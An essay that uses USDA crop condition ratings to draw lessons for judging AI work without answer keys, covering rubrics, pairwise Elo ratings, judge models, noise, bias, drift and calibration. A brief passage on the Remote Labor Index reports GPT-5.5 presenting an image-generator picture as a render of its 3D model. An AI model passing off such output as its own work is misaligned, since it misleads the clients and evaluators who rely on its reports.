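# Lessons for AI evaluation from the USDA's crop condition ratings

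## What do crop ratings have in common with evaluations of AI?

On 1 August 2016 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rated the country's corn crop as 1% very poor, 5% poor, 18% fair, 56% good and 20% excellent. USDA publishes a condition rating like this every week of the growing season for corn and other crops, including soybeans and peanuts. The rating is the share of a crop that observers place in each of five grades. It is based on the opinions of reporters, not on measurements. The reporters, who number about 3,600 according to USDA's *Crop Progress* (2026), have jobs that bring them into contact with farmers, and they fill in a weekly questionnaire about their counties. AgWeb's *How Is Crop Progress Data Collected?* describes the process as largely "windshield surveys, coffee shop talk and educated estimates".

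Forecasters usually add the top two grades together. This good-to-excellent share was 76% that week, and the harvest that followed set a record of 174.6 bushels per acre, as USDA (2017) announced the next January. Corn yields rise gradually over the years, so even an ordinary season can set a record. Analysts therefore compare each harvest with the trend yield, the harvest per acre they would expect from long-run improvement alone. Each year's harvest provides a new outcome (many researchers say "ground truth"), a later, separately measured result that can prove the rating wrong.

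Some AI evaluations also depend on opinion. A maths problem may have a known answer, and a program passes its tests or fails them, but much paid work can't be checked this way. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a job from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. The job is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, given only a recorded voiceover. Two good advertisements could look completely different, so somebody has to watch the video and judge it.

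Testers often avoid the problem by choosing tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists this as one reason AI systems score so well on standard tests while their economic effect grows more slowly. Work that is hard to grade therefore matters, but the people who grade it rarely have a later outcome to check their grades against, as crop raters do with each year's harvest. Which lessons from the crop ratings still apply when that check is often missing?

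### Ways of judging work that has no answer key

The simplest method is to score work on a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical instruction, which is to rate one answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The instruction doesn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser scale with firmer definitions. Evaluators compare the AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and grade it by whether a reasonable client would reject the AI's version, accept it, or accept it and find it better than the professional's. The paper reports the share of projects in the top two of these three grades as the "automation rate". This measure has the same form as the USDA's good-to-excellent share, which combines the top two of five grades.

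A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. Hong and her co-authors, who work at the research group Epoch AI, wrote rubrics for tasks that Epoch's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two models met 65% of the criteria. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and none reached the standard for employees. Rubrics make a grader's reasons visible, but work can meet the listed criteria without achieving its purpose. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but stopped using them as the main method because a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

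In a pairwise comparison, the grader says which of two outputs is better without scoring either. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method for tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by professionals, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. On Arena, a public website, volunteers compare the answers of two anonymous models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the rankings only if the volunteer cast it before learning the models' names.

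Turning wins and losses into a ranking takes a little mathematics. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Elo ratings that chess players know. Each system gets a number, and the gap between two numbers fixes the odds that one beats the other. On the Elo scale in the Remote Labor Index,

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) / 400)

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 200 means about 3 to 1. Because the predictions depend only on these gaps, they would stay the same if every system's rating rose by 100 points, so a reader cannot tell from the ratings alone whether any of the systems is good. Mazeika and colleagues get round this by entering the human professionals as a competitor and fixing their rating at 1,000. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) distinguishes collecting preferences, where pairwise judgements are central, from grading a student's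 solution, which needs an absolute score. Some testers combine the two kinds of measure. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, merges a rubric pass rate and pairwise ratings of analysis and presentation into a single number.

Any of these jobs can go to a person or to a judge model, which is an AI model that grades the output of other systems or its own. Judge models are cheaper and faster. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judge models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. It also lists known faults: the order of the answers can sway the verdict in pairwise comparisons, and judge models favour their own writing. Agreement is lower on harder work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that matched human experts in 66% of comparisons, but the experts matched each other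 in only 71%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their human evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, on a test where the best AI system succeeded in 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The study's evaluators may well have judged carefully, but their high agreement is weak evidence of it when nearly every project failed.

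### The two systems side by side

| | USDA crop ratings | Ratings of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | About 3,600 local reporters | Experts in the field, trained evaluators, volunteers or a judge model |
| What they rate | The crop standing in a county, week after week | A finished piece of work: an answer, a report, a video |
| Scale | Five grades, from very poor to excellent | A score, the share of rubric items met, or a win, tie or loss |
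| Weights | Counties and states count by their acreage | Varies: Mazeika and colleagues count each project once; Artificial Analysis merge three measures |
| Outcome that could show the rating wrong | The harvest, a few months later | Often none; in principle, whether a client accepts the work or it holds up in use |

Even the crop figures depend on a choice of weights. The good-to-excellent share weights "good" and "excellent" equally and gives the other three grades no weight. A condition index instead gives every grade a weight and takes the average. With weights from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent, the corn rating of 1 August 2016 comes to 3.89.

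### Noise, bias and the other statistical ideas

Suppose that 70% of a county's corn truly deserves a grade of good or better. Three reporters put the share at 62%, 71% and 77%. One of them is eight points too low, but their average is exactly 70%. This scatter is noise. Three other reporters answer 77%, 78% and 79%. They agree closely but are all too high, by eight points on average, which is bias. Choosing between the panels by how well their members agreed would mean choosing the wrong one. Judge models can present the same problem. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small ones whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly related to the scores of a human panel.

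In real data we don't know the true figure, so a small change is hard to interpret. USDA's *Crop Progress* (2016) shows the share of corn rated good to excellent falling from 76% to 74% in the week after the rating at the start of this section. The crop may have got slightly worse, or the reporters may have rated it slightly differently.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square, R-squared, is easier to interpret. In two of four invented seasons, the good-to-excellent share ends at 48%, and the harvests are 14 and 6 bushels per acre below trend yield. In the other two, the share ends at 76%, and the harvests are 6 and 14 bushels above trend. A forecaster who ignores the ratings and always predicts trend yield misses by 14, 6, 6 and 14 bushels. The squares of those errors add up to 464.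 A forecaster who uses the ratings predicts 10 bushels below trend when the share is 48% and 10 above when it is 76%. Each of those forecasts misses by 4 bushels, so the squared errors add up to 64. Using the ratings therefore reduces the total by 400, or 86%. That fraction is R-squared, the share of variance explained, and the correlation is its square root, 0.93.

The real figure for US corn is close to this. *How Should We Use Within-Season Crop Condition Ratings for Corn and Soybeans?*, a University of Illinois analysis published in farmdoc daily, found that end-of-season ratings explained about 85% of the variation in yield around its trend from 1986 to 2016. This figure measures predictive validity, or how closely ratings track the outcome, and can't be computed without outcomes. It can be high even when the ratings have a large bias. Adding ten points to every rating in the invented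 example would leave R-squared at 86%, because the ratings would still rise and fall with the harvest.

Whether a rating is biased depends on its scale anchor, the reference point that fixes what each grade means. In USDA's *Crop Progress/Crop Weather Terms and Definitions*, "good" means that yield prospects are normal. A field on course for 165 bushels per acre is excellent if a normal yield is 150, but only fair once normal has risen to 175. In AI evaluation, the anchor may be a professional's deliverable, a reasonable client or an employer's standard, and the same percentage can mean very different things under each. In late May 2017, reporters rated 65% of US corn good or excellent, from which farmdoc daily projected a yield of about 164 bushels per acre. Epoch's best models also scored 65%, but Hong and colleagues say that every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision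 or rejected if a human had submitted it.

*SurveyEval* (2025), a paper on AI-written reviews of academic literature, reports that judge models given only a rubric often grade leniently and cluster their scores near the top. *SurveyEval* therefore also gives the judge model a human-written review of the same topic, which makes the scores separate the systems more clearly.

Rater drift is a change over time in the grade that raters give to work of the same quality. For example, a teacher gives an essay 6 out of 10 in January and gives 7 to an equally good one in June. To someone who sees only the grades, the rise could equally mean that the class has improved. Regrading some of January's essays in June would show which explanation is right, if the teacher did not recognise them. Crop ratings can't be checked this way, because nobody can regrade the crop of 1986. The first soybean rating of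 the season rose by about half a point a year from 1986 to 2016, roughly 15 points in all, and farmdoc daily could not explain the rise. The possible causes it lists include the weather, earlier planting, changes in USDA's methods and a change in who the reporters are, only some of which would count as drift.

Calibration means correcting ratings by means of cases whose outcome is known. That projection of 164 bushels is an example. Corn usually looks healthy in May, and in a minority of years drought then ruins it, so the first rating of a season runs higher on average than the last. Since 1999 the gap had averaged about eight points. farmdoc daily therefore cut the 65% to 57% and put the result into a formula fitted to past harvests:

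0.7134 × 57 + 123.67 = 164.3 bushels per acre

Without the correction the forecast would have been 170.0. Both steps borrow from earlier seasons, and both assume that the new season resembles them.

That assumption can fail badly. The Center for AI Safety built a judge model for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on four older AI models, setting a single threshold so that it accepted about as much of their work as human evaluators had, 3.3%. The judge model then graded two newer models and accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas human evaluators had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively. The Center attributes the higher rates to the judge model's inability to operate professional software well enough to inspect the work. For example, GPT-5.5 had presented a picture from an image generator as a render of its 3D model, and a grader has to open the 3D file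 to notice. The judge model still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation (one based only on order) of 0.90. The test treated the human verdicts as ground truth, although they were themselves opinions about what a reasonable client would accept.

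## How does the USDA turn thousands of opinions into one figure?

The corn rating published on Monday, 1 August 2016, described the crop as of the day before. The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), the USDA's statistics arm, follows this schedule every week from early April to the end of November. Reporters send in their answers by noon on Monday, and NASS publishes the national figures at 4 p.m. Eastern time. In between, its staff check the answers and average them in stages, from county to state to nation.

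### Who the reporters are

Most reporters are county, state or federal employees, according to NASS's *Supporting Statement*, which justifies the agency's field-crop surveys to the White House budget office. They include extension agents, who advise farmers on behalf of state universities, and staff of the Farm Service Agency, which runs federal farm programmes locally. Others teach agriculture in schools, or farm and also interview other farmers for NASS. None are paid for reporting. NASS aims for at least one report from each county each week, but AgWeb quotes Lance Honig of NASS as saying that some counties no longer have an extension agent. A county may therefore go without a report or share a reporter with its neighbours. The loss of agents could also affect the panel's standards.

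Published counts of the reporters differ mainly because they come from different years. NASS's *Crop Progress and Condition Metadata*, written shortly after the 2001 season, gives more than 5,000. USDA gave about 3,600 in April 2019 and again in September 2026, so that is the current figure. The "nearly 4,000" in some accounts probably dates from the years between those two counts.

The figure of 3,600 seems to be the size of the panel, not the number of people who reply in a given week. The statistical part of NASS's March 2023 *Supporting Statement* lists a panel of 3,345 people, whom NASS contacted 40 times in the most recent year reported. Those 133,800 requests brought 70,646 replies, a response rate of 52.8%. An average week therefore rested on about 1,770 replies, roughly half the number that USDA quotes. *Crop Progress and Condition Layers*, a NASS research document (Rosales, 2021),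 notes that more experts usually report from the areas most important to a crop and in the peak weeks of its season.

NASS calls this a non-probability survey. In a probability survey, statisticians draw names at random from a list, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. They use those chances to calculate a margin of error, which is how far the result is likely to be from the truth. NASS surveys farmers this way for its official estimates of major crops such as corn, but it chooses crop reporters for what their jobs allow them to see, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the condition rating in the same way. A large panel doesn't solve the problem, because 3,600 people with similar jobs may share blind spots. The volunteers who vote on Arena are also a non-probability sample, and collecting more votes would not change that.

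In return, NASS gets its answers quickly. It allows about ten days to collect responses for most of its monthly and quarterly surveys, but the condition survey has to be faster because it fills the gaps between monthly crop reports. The tight schedule also leaves little time to phone people who haven't replied.

### What the reporters do

NASS sends reporters written instructions at the start of each season and contacts them periodically afterwards. They also get refresher training in the spring, according to *Here come the first USDA corn and soybean condition ratings of 2026* (2026), an article from the farm-market news service Pro Farmer. Each reporter divides the county's crop among five grades so that the shares add up to 100%. The table paraphrases USDA's definitions.

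| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Very poor | Extreme loss of potential yield; the crop has failed or nearly failed |
| Poor | Heavy loss of potential yield, for example from drought, disease or waterlogged soil |
| Fair | Worse than normal; the crop may lose some yield, but how much is unknown |
| Good | Normal yield prospects; enough moisture, and only minor trouble from disease, insects and weeds |
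| Excellent | Above-normal yield prospects; little or no stress, and negligible disease, insects and weeds |

The definitions mix what a reporter can see now, such as weeds, with a forecast of the harvest. They contain no numbers, so each reporter must decide where a heavy loss becomes an extreme one. USDA calls them guidelines only and warns that interpretations may vary from state to state. Published versions of the definitions also differ. Pro Farmer's *How USDA evaluates crop conditions* defines "good" as prospects that are "normal or above normal", which overlaps with "excellent".

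Reporters base their answers on what they saw and heard during the week. AgWeb describes the routine of Steve Johnson of Iowa State University, who had been a volunteer reporter for 15 years. Every Sunday evening in the season, he drives a fixed route through his county (72 miles on the night before the interview), and he reports on Monday morning. Johnson calls the method very subjective but says the fixed route gives him a good comparison from year to year. The route is a sensible way to notice change, but his ratings will be too high every week if the fields along the road are better than those out of sight.

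Reporters rate only the crop that farmers still expect to harvest. Chris Hawthorn of NASS told Pro Farmer that once a disaster destroys a field, its acres are "taken out of the equation". Suppose a county has 100,000 acres of corn, of which 60,000 are good or excellent, and a flood destroys 10,000 of the other 40,000. The good-to-excellent share rises from 60% to 67%, because the 60,000 acres are now out of 90,000, even though the county will harvest less corn. An AI test that left out every task on which a system crashed would inflate the system's score in the same way.

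Most reporters fill in the questionnaire on Friday or early on Monday, and a few do so on Thursday or over the weekend. All of them must describe the crop as of Sunday, so anyone who answers earlier has to project its condition. On a Friday in a dry July, a reporter might have to decide whether to count on rain forecast for the weekend. USDA acknowledges that these projections add uncertainty, but they matter less than they once did. Shortly after the 2001 season, about half of the data arrived on Monday mornings. By the end of 2020, more than 95% came through a website, and most now arrives on Monday.

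Reporters also differ in precision. Rosales notes that some round the share in each grade to the nearest ten per cent, while others give one or two decimal places. When a crop declines slowly, a reporter who rounds to tens may report no change for several weeks and then a sudden jump.

### How NASS checks the reports

Staff in NASS's field offices compare each county's figures with the previous week's and with surrounding counties' current figures. They also consider the weather and any comments from the reporters. If one county's good-to-excellent share fell from 80% to 40% in a week while its neighbours held steady, the cause could be a hailstorm or a typing error. Honig says the offices look for glaring errors and follow up on reports that seem wrong or incomplete. These checks catch mistakes, but they could also make staff suspicious of an unusual report that is correct.

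The state figures then go to the Agricultural Statistics Board, the part of NASS that compiles the national summary. The Board compares each state's figures with those of surrounding states. Bundy, Gensini and colleagues (2026) write in *Surveys and satellites* that NASS also checks the data against long-term averages, but USDA's own account mentions historical averages only for the questions about progress, such as how much of the corn is mature. The difference matters because questioning every condition rating far from its long-term average might smooth away the unusual seasons that the ratings are supposed to reveal. NASS can revise a published figure the following week.

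### From counties to the nation

NASS averages the answers when a county has several reporters. A county often has only one or two, which makes its figures unstable, as Rosales points out. NASS designed the survey to produce state and national estimates, partly to protect the privacy of farmers who grow most of the crop in their county.

To combine the counties of a state, NASS weights each one by its acreage of the crop. The number of reporters makes no difference to a county's weight. Consequently, the only reporter in a county with 200,000 acres of corn has four times as much influence as either of two reporters who share a county with 100,000. States combine in the same way:

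national share in a grade = sum of (each state's acres × its share in that grade) / total acres

Sources disagree about which acres go into this formula because USDA changed the rule. In August 2016 it weighted each state by the acres planted there in 2015. By April 2019 it had switched to each state's average planted acres over the previous three crop years, and it still used that rule in September 2026.

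The ratings for Iowa and Colorado in the week ending 6 September 2026 make a good example because they are far apart. Iowa plants much more corn than Colorado. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Iowa plants nine acres for every one in Colorado, which gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Grade | Iowa | Colorado | Both states, by acreage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 2% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Poor | 4% | 36% | 7.2% |
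| Fair | 17% | 13% | 16.6% |
| Good | 58% | 35% | 55.7% |
| Excellent | 19% | 0% | 17.1% |

The "good" figure, for instance, is 0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 35 = 55.7. Adding the "excellent" figure gives a good-to-excellent share of 72.8%, close to Iowa's own 77%. A simple average would have given Colorado's 35% the same weight as Iowa's 77%, for a result of 56%.

Switching from one year's acreage to a three-year average makes much less difference. Suppose Colorado planted an unusually large area one year, and its portion of the two-state total rose from one acre in ten to one in eight. Using that year's acreage alone would lower the combined share from 72.8% to 71.8%. With a three-year average, the share would fall by less.

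The national figure can also be less sensitive to the weights than the two-state example suggests. The corn rating covers 18 states, which planted 91% of the 2025 corn acreage. In the same week of September 2026, USDA put the national good-to-excellent share at 56%, while a simple average of the 18 state figures was 54%. The simple average gives too much weight to states that grow relatively little corn, but the resulting errors partly cancelled out that week because Pennsylvania was at 91% and North Carolina at 13%.

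Weighting by acreage counts an acre in a high-yielding state the same as an acre anywhere else, so the result describes the condition of the average acre. Pro Farmer's index instead weights states by how much they produce, which gives Iowa more weight.

### Two ways to summarise five grades

At the end of this process NASS has five national percentages, and the weekly report prints all of them. The good-to-excellent share uses only two of them, which for corn on 1 August 2016 gives 56 + 20 = 76%. The condition index uses all five. Rosales gives the formula for the version that runs from 1 to 5:

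condition index = (5 × excellent + 4 × good + 3 × fair + 2 × poor + 1 × very poor) / 100

For the same week,

(5 × 20 + 4 × 56 + 3 × 18 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 100 = 389 / 100 = 3.89

A crop that is entirely excellent scores 5 and one that is entirely very poor scores 1, so an index of 3.89 means the average acre is just below "good". An analyst can calculate the index for each state and then average by acreage, or average the grades first, and get the same result. In the example above, Iowa's index is 3.88 and Colorado's is 2.67, and both methods give 3.76.

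The two summaries can lead to different conclusions about which crop is in better shape. In September 2026, Colorado and Texas each had 35% of their corn rated good or excellent, but 52% of Colorado's corn was rated poor or very poor, compared with 35% of Texas's. Only the index reflects this difference, at 2.67 for Colorado and 2.99 for Texas. Similarly, if ten percentage points of a crop moved from excellent to good, the good-to-excellent share would stay the same, but the index would fall by 0.1.

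One weakness of the index is that it treats every step between grades as equal. Moving an acre from very poor to poor raises the index as much as moving it from good to excellent, but USDA's definitions don't imply that both steps add the same number of bushels. Some analysts use other weights.

Small movements in either summary also call for caution because USDA publishes whole percentages. Rounding can shift the good-to-excellent share by up to one point from its unrounded value. The published share may therefore stay the same from one week to the next despite a slight change in conditions, or move by a point when almost nothing has changed.

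### Changes in 2025 and 2026

USDA is changing how it gathers other crop data. On 1 September 2026 it announced a plan to modernize data collection (USDA, *Secretary Rollins Unveils Plan to Modernize Agricultural Data Collection*, 2026). According to *Turning to Technology, USDA Leaders Want Fewer Surprises in Acreage, Yield Estimates* (Clayton, 2026), the plan includes surveys that are easier for farmers to fill in, more satellite information and possibly data from precision agriculture, such as the records that modern farm machines keep as they work. Earlier in the season USDA had already begun to make more use of the acreage figures that farmers report to the Farm Service Agency (Martin, *New USDA Approach Strengthens Crop Predictions*, 2026). This lets USDA focus its yield survey on yields.

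These changes mainly concern the acreage and yield estimates. A week after the announcement, USDA described the condition survey as it had in November 2023, with about 3,600 reporters and the same review and three-year weights. Better acreage data could still affect the condition rating through those weights, though the Iowa and Colorado example suggests the effect would be small.

Replacing reporters with satellites would be a much larger change, because they measure different things. Satellite indices of crop health rely on the greenness and temperature of the leaves, and corn loses its green colour as it ripens even in a perfect season. Bundy and colleagues argue that reporters can tell this normal ageing from damage, so they are less likely to mistake a ripening crop for a failing one late in the season.

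## How well do crop ratings predict the harvest?

US farmers harvested 108.6 bushels of corn per acre in 1991 and 123.1 in 2012. But the 2012 harvest was much worse relative to what was normal at the time, because technology and farm management had improved over those 21 years. A fair test of the ratings therefore has to compare each harvest with its trend yield, which is the yield expected that year given long-term improvement.

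### Taking out the trend

Analysts usually fit a straight line to the yields of all the years under study and measure how far each harvest is from it. Kub (2021), in *Good Corn Conditions in June Don't Necessarily Mean Good Corn Yields*, puts the 1991 harvest 12 bushels below trend yield and the 2012 harvest 37 below. These figures imply a trend yield of 120.6 bushels in 1991 and 160.1 in 2012, a rise of about 1.88 bushels a year.

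Another way to do the same thing is to restate every harvest in the technology of the final year. Bundy, Gensini and colleagues (2024), in *United States crop conditions*, use a formula that amounts to this:

adjusted yield = actual yield + yearly rise × (final year − harvest year)

Adding 1.88 bushels per acre for each of the 21 years from 1991 to 2012 raises the 1991 yield to 108.6 + 1.88 × 21 = 148.1 bushels per acre, 25 more than farmers actually got in 2012.

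Skipping this step can hide a real relationship. Bain and Fortenbery (2017), in *Impact of Crop Condition Reports on National and Local Wheat Markets*, compared 13 weekly ratings of winter wheat with final yields from 1986 to 2010 and left the trend in. At the national level, none of the 13 was a statistically significant predictor at the usual 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship that strong more than 5% of the time. Bundy and colleagues (2026) removed the trend and found a significant relationship for winter wheat in every week they examined. The two studies cover different years, so the trend may not fully explain the difference.

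The straight line is still an assumption. If yields improved faster in some decades than in others, the line would make some ordinary harvests look good or bad, and accurate ratings of those crops would look wrong.

### The harvest figure is also an estimate

USDA has to estimate the national harvest because nobody weighs the whole crop. AgriNews' *USDA confirms lower corn yields* (2026) describes how USDA made its November 2026 forecasts. Survey workers visited randomly selected plots in the states that usually grow about 75% of the crop. They return to such plots each month from September, count what is growing, and harvest and weigh it once it is mature. After the farmer harvests the field, they sample another plot to find out how much grain the machines left behind. USDA also interviewed about 6,300 producers about their probable yields. The Agricultural Statistics Board then reviewed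 these results alongside other evidence, including satellite images.

The estimates can still change a good deal at this stage. Between October and November 2026, USDA cut its estimate for Illinois corn from 208 to 200 bushels per acre. The final figure, published in January, is also an estimate.

Random errors in the yield figures make the ratings look less accurate than they are. If survey error accounted for a tenth of the variation in published yields, even perfect ratings could explain only 90% of it. A shared influence could inflate the ratings' apparent accuracy, because the Board that compiles them also settles the yield estimates and considers the weather and the crop's progress in doing so. If its members' general impression of a season affected both numbers, the two would agree more closely than they should. The plots and interviews limit this risk because neither relies on the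 crop reporters, so the harvest is a much more independent check than a second opinion would be.

### Accuracy grows through the season

*When Should We Start Paying Attention to Crop Condition Ratings* (Irwin and Good, 2017) compares the share of the crop rated good or excellent at three points in the season with trend-adjusted yields from 1986 to 2016. The table shows the share of yield variance that the ratings explained and the equivalent reduction in a forecaster's typical error, compared with always predicting trend yield. The reduction in error is smaller because variance uses squared errors.

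| Rating | Corn: variance explained | Corn: cut in typical error | Soybeans: variance explained | Soybeans: cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of the season | 8% | 4% | 15% | 8% |
| Mid-July | 69% | 44% | 35% | 19% |
| Final | 85% | 61% | 71% | 46% |

The first corn rating is almost useless for forecasting the harvest. With only 31 seasons of data, chance alone could produce the 8%. By mid-July the corn ratings predict the harvest well, but the soybean ratings are still far from doing so.

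The two crops differ because their yields depend on the weather at different times. Corn's critical reproductive period runs from about late June to late July, and soybeans' runs from late July to late August. A mid-July corn rating therefore already reflects much of the weather that matters most, but a soybean rating can't yet. This pattern is good evidence that reporters respond to what happens in the fields, because the ratings of both crops would improve together if reporters were only becoming more careful as the season went on.

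Irwin and Good advise waiting until mid-July for corn and mid-August for soybeans before relying on the ratings for a forecast. They also think earlier ratings have some value, since the correlation with yield reaches about 0.40 by mid-June. Irwin and Hubbs (2018), in *What to Make of High Early Season Crop Condition Ratings for Corn?*, are more cautious about corn and put the early correlation at 0.2 to 0.4. The correlation then climbs to about 0.82 by the second week of July and stays near that level. A correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variance, compared with 67% for a correlation of 0.82.

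The 85% for the final corn rating partly reflects knowledge of the result. Farmers are already harvesting when reporters give their last ratings, and a reporter who talks to farmers will hear how much grain they are getting. The mid-July figure of 69% is more impressive because those ratings come well before the harvest. They are also more useful, as Irwin and Good note that a forecast based on the last rating comes too late to be worth much.

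### Why early ratings run high

farmdoc daily explains how the gap between a season's first and last ratings, which looks like optimism, can arise without any reporter making a mistake. Suppose that four seasons in five are normal and end with 70% of the corn rated good or excellent, while the fifth brings a drought and ends at 30%. Every May the reporters see healthy fields and correctly rate 70% of the corn good or excellent. But the average final rating is (4 × 70 + 30) / 5 = 62%, so the first ratings are on average eight points higher than the final ones. The gap comes from skewed outcomes, since a crop that starts in good condition can get much worse but only a little better.

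From 1986 to 2016, the share of corn rated good to excellent fell by an average of 4.9 percentage points between the first rating of the season and the last. Most of that decline came from the droughts of 1988 and 2012, when the share fell by 45 and 52 points. In the other 29 seasons, the average fall was less than two points.

Soybeans fit the explanation less well. Their share fell in 25 of the 31 seasons and rose in only four. Even without the three largest falls, in 1999, 2003 and 2012, the average decline is 4.6 points. If most soybean seasons ended roughly as they began, the share would have risen more often. Soybean reporters may start out too optimistic, or the crop may usually deteriorate a little. The gap between first and last ratings also widened for both crops around 1999, and nobody has established why.

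Kub gives two examples of a good start followed by a poor harvest. In 1991, reporters rated 81% of the corn good or excellent at the start of the season, the highest first rating in the 30 years she examined, but the harvest came in 12 bushels below trend. In early June 2012, they rated 72% good or excellent. They couldn't have seen the drought damage, which came later that summer, and the harvest ended up 37 bushels below trend.

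Those early ratings were too high as forecasts, though they may have described the fields accurately at the time. USDA's definitions cover yield prospects, which in May include the risk of a drought in July. A reporter who fully accounted for that risk would mark down a healthy crop every spring. In most seasons the reporter would look too pessimistic, although the ratings would be right on average.

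A low early rating is more informative than a high one. Kub found a correlation of only 0.23 between the first June rating and how far the yield ended above or below trend, or about 5% of the variance. But almost all the seasons that began with 60% or less of the corn in the top two grades ended with relatively poor yields, including 1993, 1995, 2002 and 2019. The exception she mentions is 1992, which began at 47% and finished nine bushels above trend.

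Irwin and Good found that the first rating seldom fell below 60% for corn or 50% for soybeans. Ratings that vary so little can't explain much of the difference between a record harvest and a disastrous one. An AI test on which nearly every system scores close to the maximum has the same limitation, even if every score is correct.

### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

The 2025 corn harvest set a record of 186.5 bushels per acre. Extending the trend line from Kub's figures gives about 184.5 bushels for 2025, so the record crop was only about two bushels above normal. A rating system that compares each crop with normal should have rated it only slightly better than usual.

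The same line reaches about 186.4 bushels in 2026, and the ratings that year pointed to something lower. Reporters put 57% of the corn in the top two grades in late August, a drop of three points in a week, according to Perkins (2026), in *57% of U.S. corn, 60% of soybeans good to excellent*. The figure was still 57% four weeks later, as reported by Perkins (2026), in *57% of U.S. corn, 58% of soybeans good to excellent*. Irwin and Hubbs fitted a formula to the final ratings and yields of 1986 to 2017, which turns that share into a yield at 2018 levels of technology:

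0.718 × 57 + 126.32 = 167.2 bushels per acre

Adding eight years of improvement at 1.88 bushels a year raises this to about 182. USDA's November forecast was 179.6, roughly seven bushels below the extended trend line. The ratings correctly indicated a below-trend yield, and an eight-year-old formula came within three bushels of the forecast. January's final estimate could still change the comparison.

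Ratings were also high in a state that was doing well. Reporters put 72% of Iowa's corn in the top two grades in early October, according to the Times Republican's *Crop condition dips slightly as Iowa farmers face another wet week* (2026). In November USDA forecast a record yield of 219 bushels per acre for Iowa, nine more than in 2025, and expected yields to fall by 14 bushels in Illinois and nine in Indiana. Iowa's October rating had just fallen three points after one of the wettest Septembers on record, but USDA left its yield forecast for the state unchanged in November. The wet weather was delaying the harvest, so some of the drop may have reflected the delay more than any loss of grain.

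USDA forecast a record national soybean yield of 53.3 bushels per acre, even though only 58% of the crop was in the top two grades in late September. The forecast is just 0.3 bushels above the 2025 yield, so the record is compatible with an unremarkable season and is not clear evidence against the ratings.

### What traders do with the ratings

Crop traders have money at stake, so their reactions to the ratings are another test of whether they contain useful information. These traders buy and sell futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a crop at a fixed price on a later date. If a report shows that the corn crop is worse than traders thought, they should expect a smaller supply, and the futures price should rise.

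*The Value of USDA Crop Progress and Condition Information* (Lehecka, 2014) measures how corn and soybean futures prices reacted to USDA's reports from 1986 to 2012. USDA publishes each report after the day's trading ends, so the paper uses the change from that day's closing price to the next opening price. The variance of these changes was 1.49 times as high for corn, and 1.37 times as high for soybeans, as on the two trading days before and after. Reports from early and late in the season, which cover only planting or harvesting progress, had no clear effect. This suggests that traders were reacting mainly to the condition ratings.

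Prices reacted most strongly in July and August, when the ratings were most informative. In July the variance of price changes after a report was about double its normal level for both crops, and in August it was 2.47 times normal for corn and 2.36 times for soybeans. Doubling the variance makes the typical price move about 1.4 times as large. Lehecka found no consistent reaction before 1996. He suggests that shrinking government grain stocks may have made news about the next harvest more important, and that the internet may have brought the reports to more traders sooner.

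Traders may still make too much of the early ratings. Outside July and August, the market reacted consistently only in May, and only for corn. Lehecka thinks this may reflect news about planting dates or the arrival of the season's first condition ratings, which are a poor guide to the harvest. In 2018, the first rating put 79% of the corn in the top two grades, and futures prices fell sharply over the following weeks. Irwin and Hubbs concluded that the market had given the high ratings more weight than history would suggest. Their own yield forecast, which gave the ratings less weight, was only two bushels per acre above USDA's trend projection. One season isn't enough to show that traders overreact, and Kub later listed 2018 among the years when a good start led to a good harvest.

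Wheat ratings can be informative without moving prices. In Washington state, Bain and Fortenbery found that ratings from the first week of the rating season explained 17% of the variation in winter wheat yields, while those from the thirteenth week explained 59%. Yet wheat futures moved no more after a report than on other days between 1986 and 2007, and they moved less between 2008 and 2014. In the second period, the average overnight change in the Kansas City price was 1.3 cents a bushel after a report and 2.4 cents on other days.

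Bain and Fortenbery offer several explanations. Traders may already have worked out what the report would contain. The ratings also combine types of wheat that have different uses and separate prices. They think the most likely explanation is that American wheat matters less to the world price. The United States grew less than 8.5% of the world's wheat in 2016/17, compared with 38% of its corn and 33% of its soybeans. Prices may therefore fail to react to an accurate rating, because a reaction depends on whether traders learn something useful from it.

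### Ten crops, and a comparison with satellites

Most of this evidence comes from corn and soybeans. The 2026 study by Bundy and colleagues covers ten crops from 1986 to 2023, although the records for oats, peanuts and rice begin in 1996. For each week of the season, the researchers measured how much of the variation in trend-adjusted yield the condition index explained. They did the same for three satellite indices, one based mainly on vegetation greenness, one on vegetation temperature, and one that averages the two.

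| Crop | Yield variance explained by the ratings at their best |
|---|---|
| Corn, barley | About 75% |
| Peanuts, sorghum, soybeans, spring wheat, winter wheat | 50–65% |
| Oats | 29% |
| Cotton, rice | No statistically significant week |

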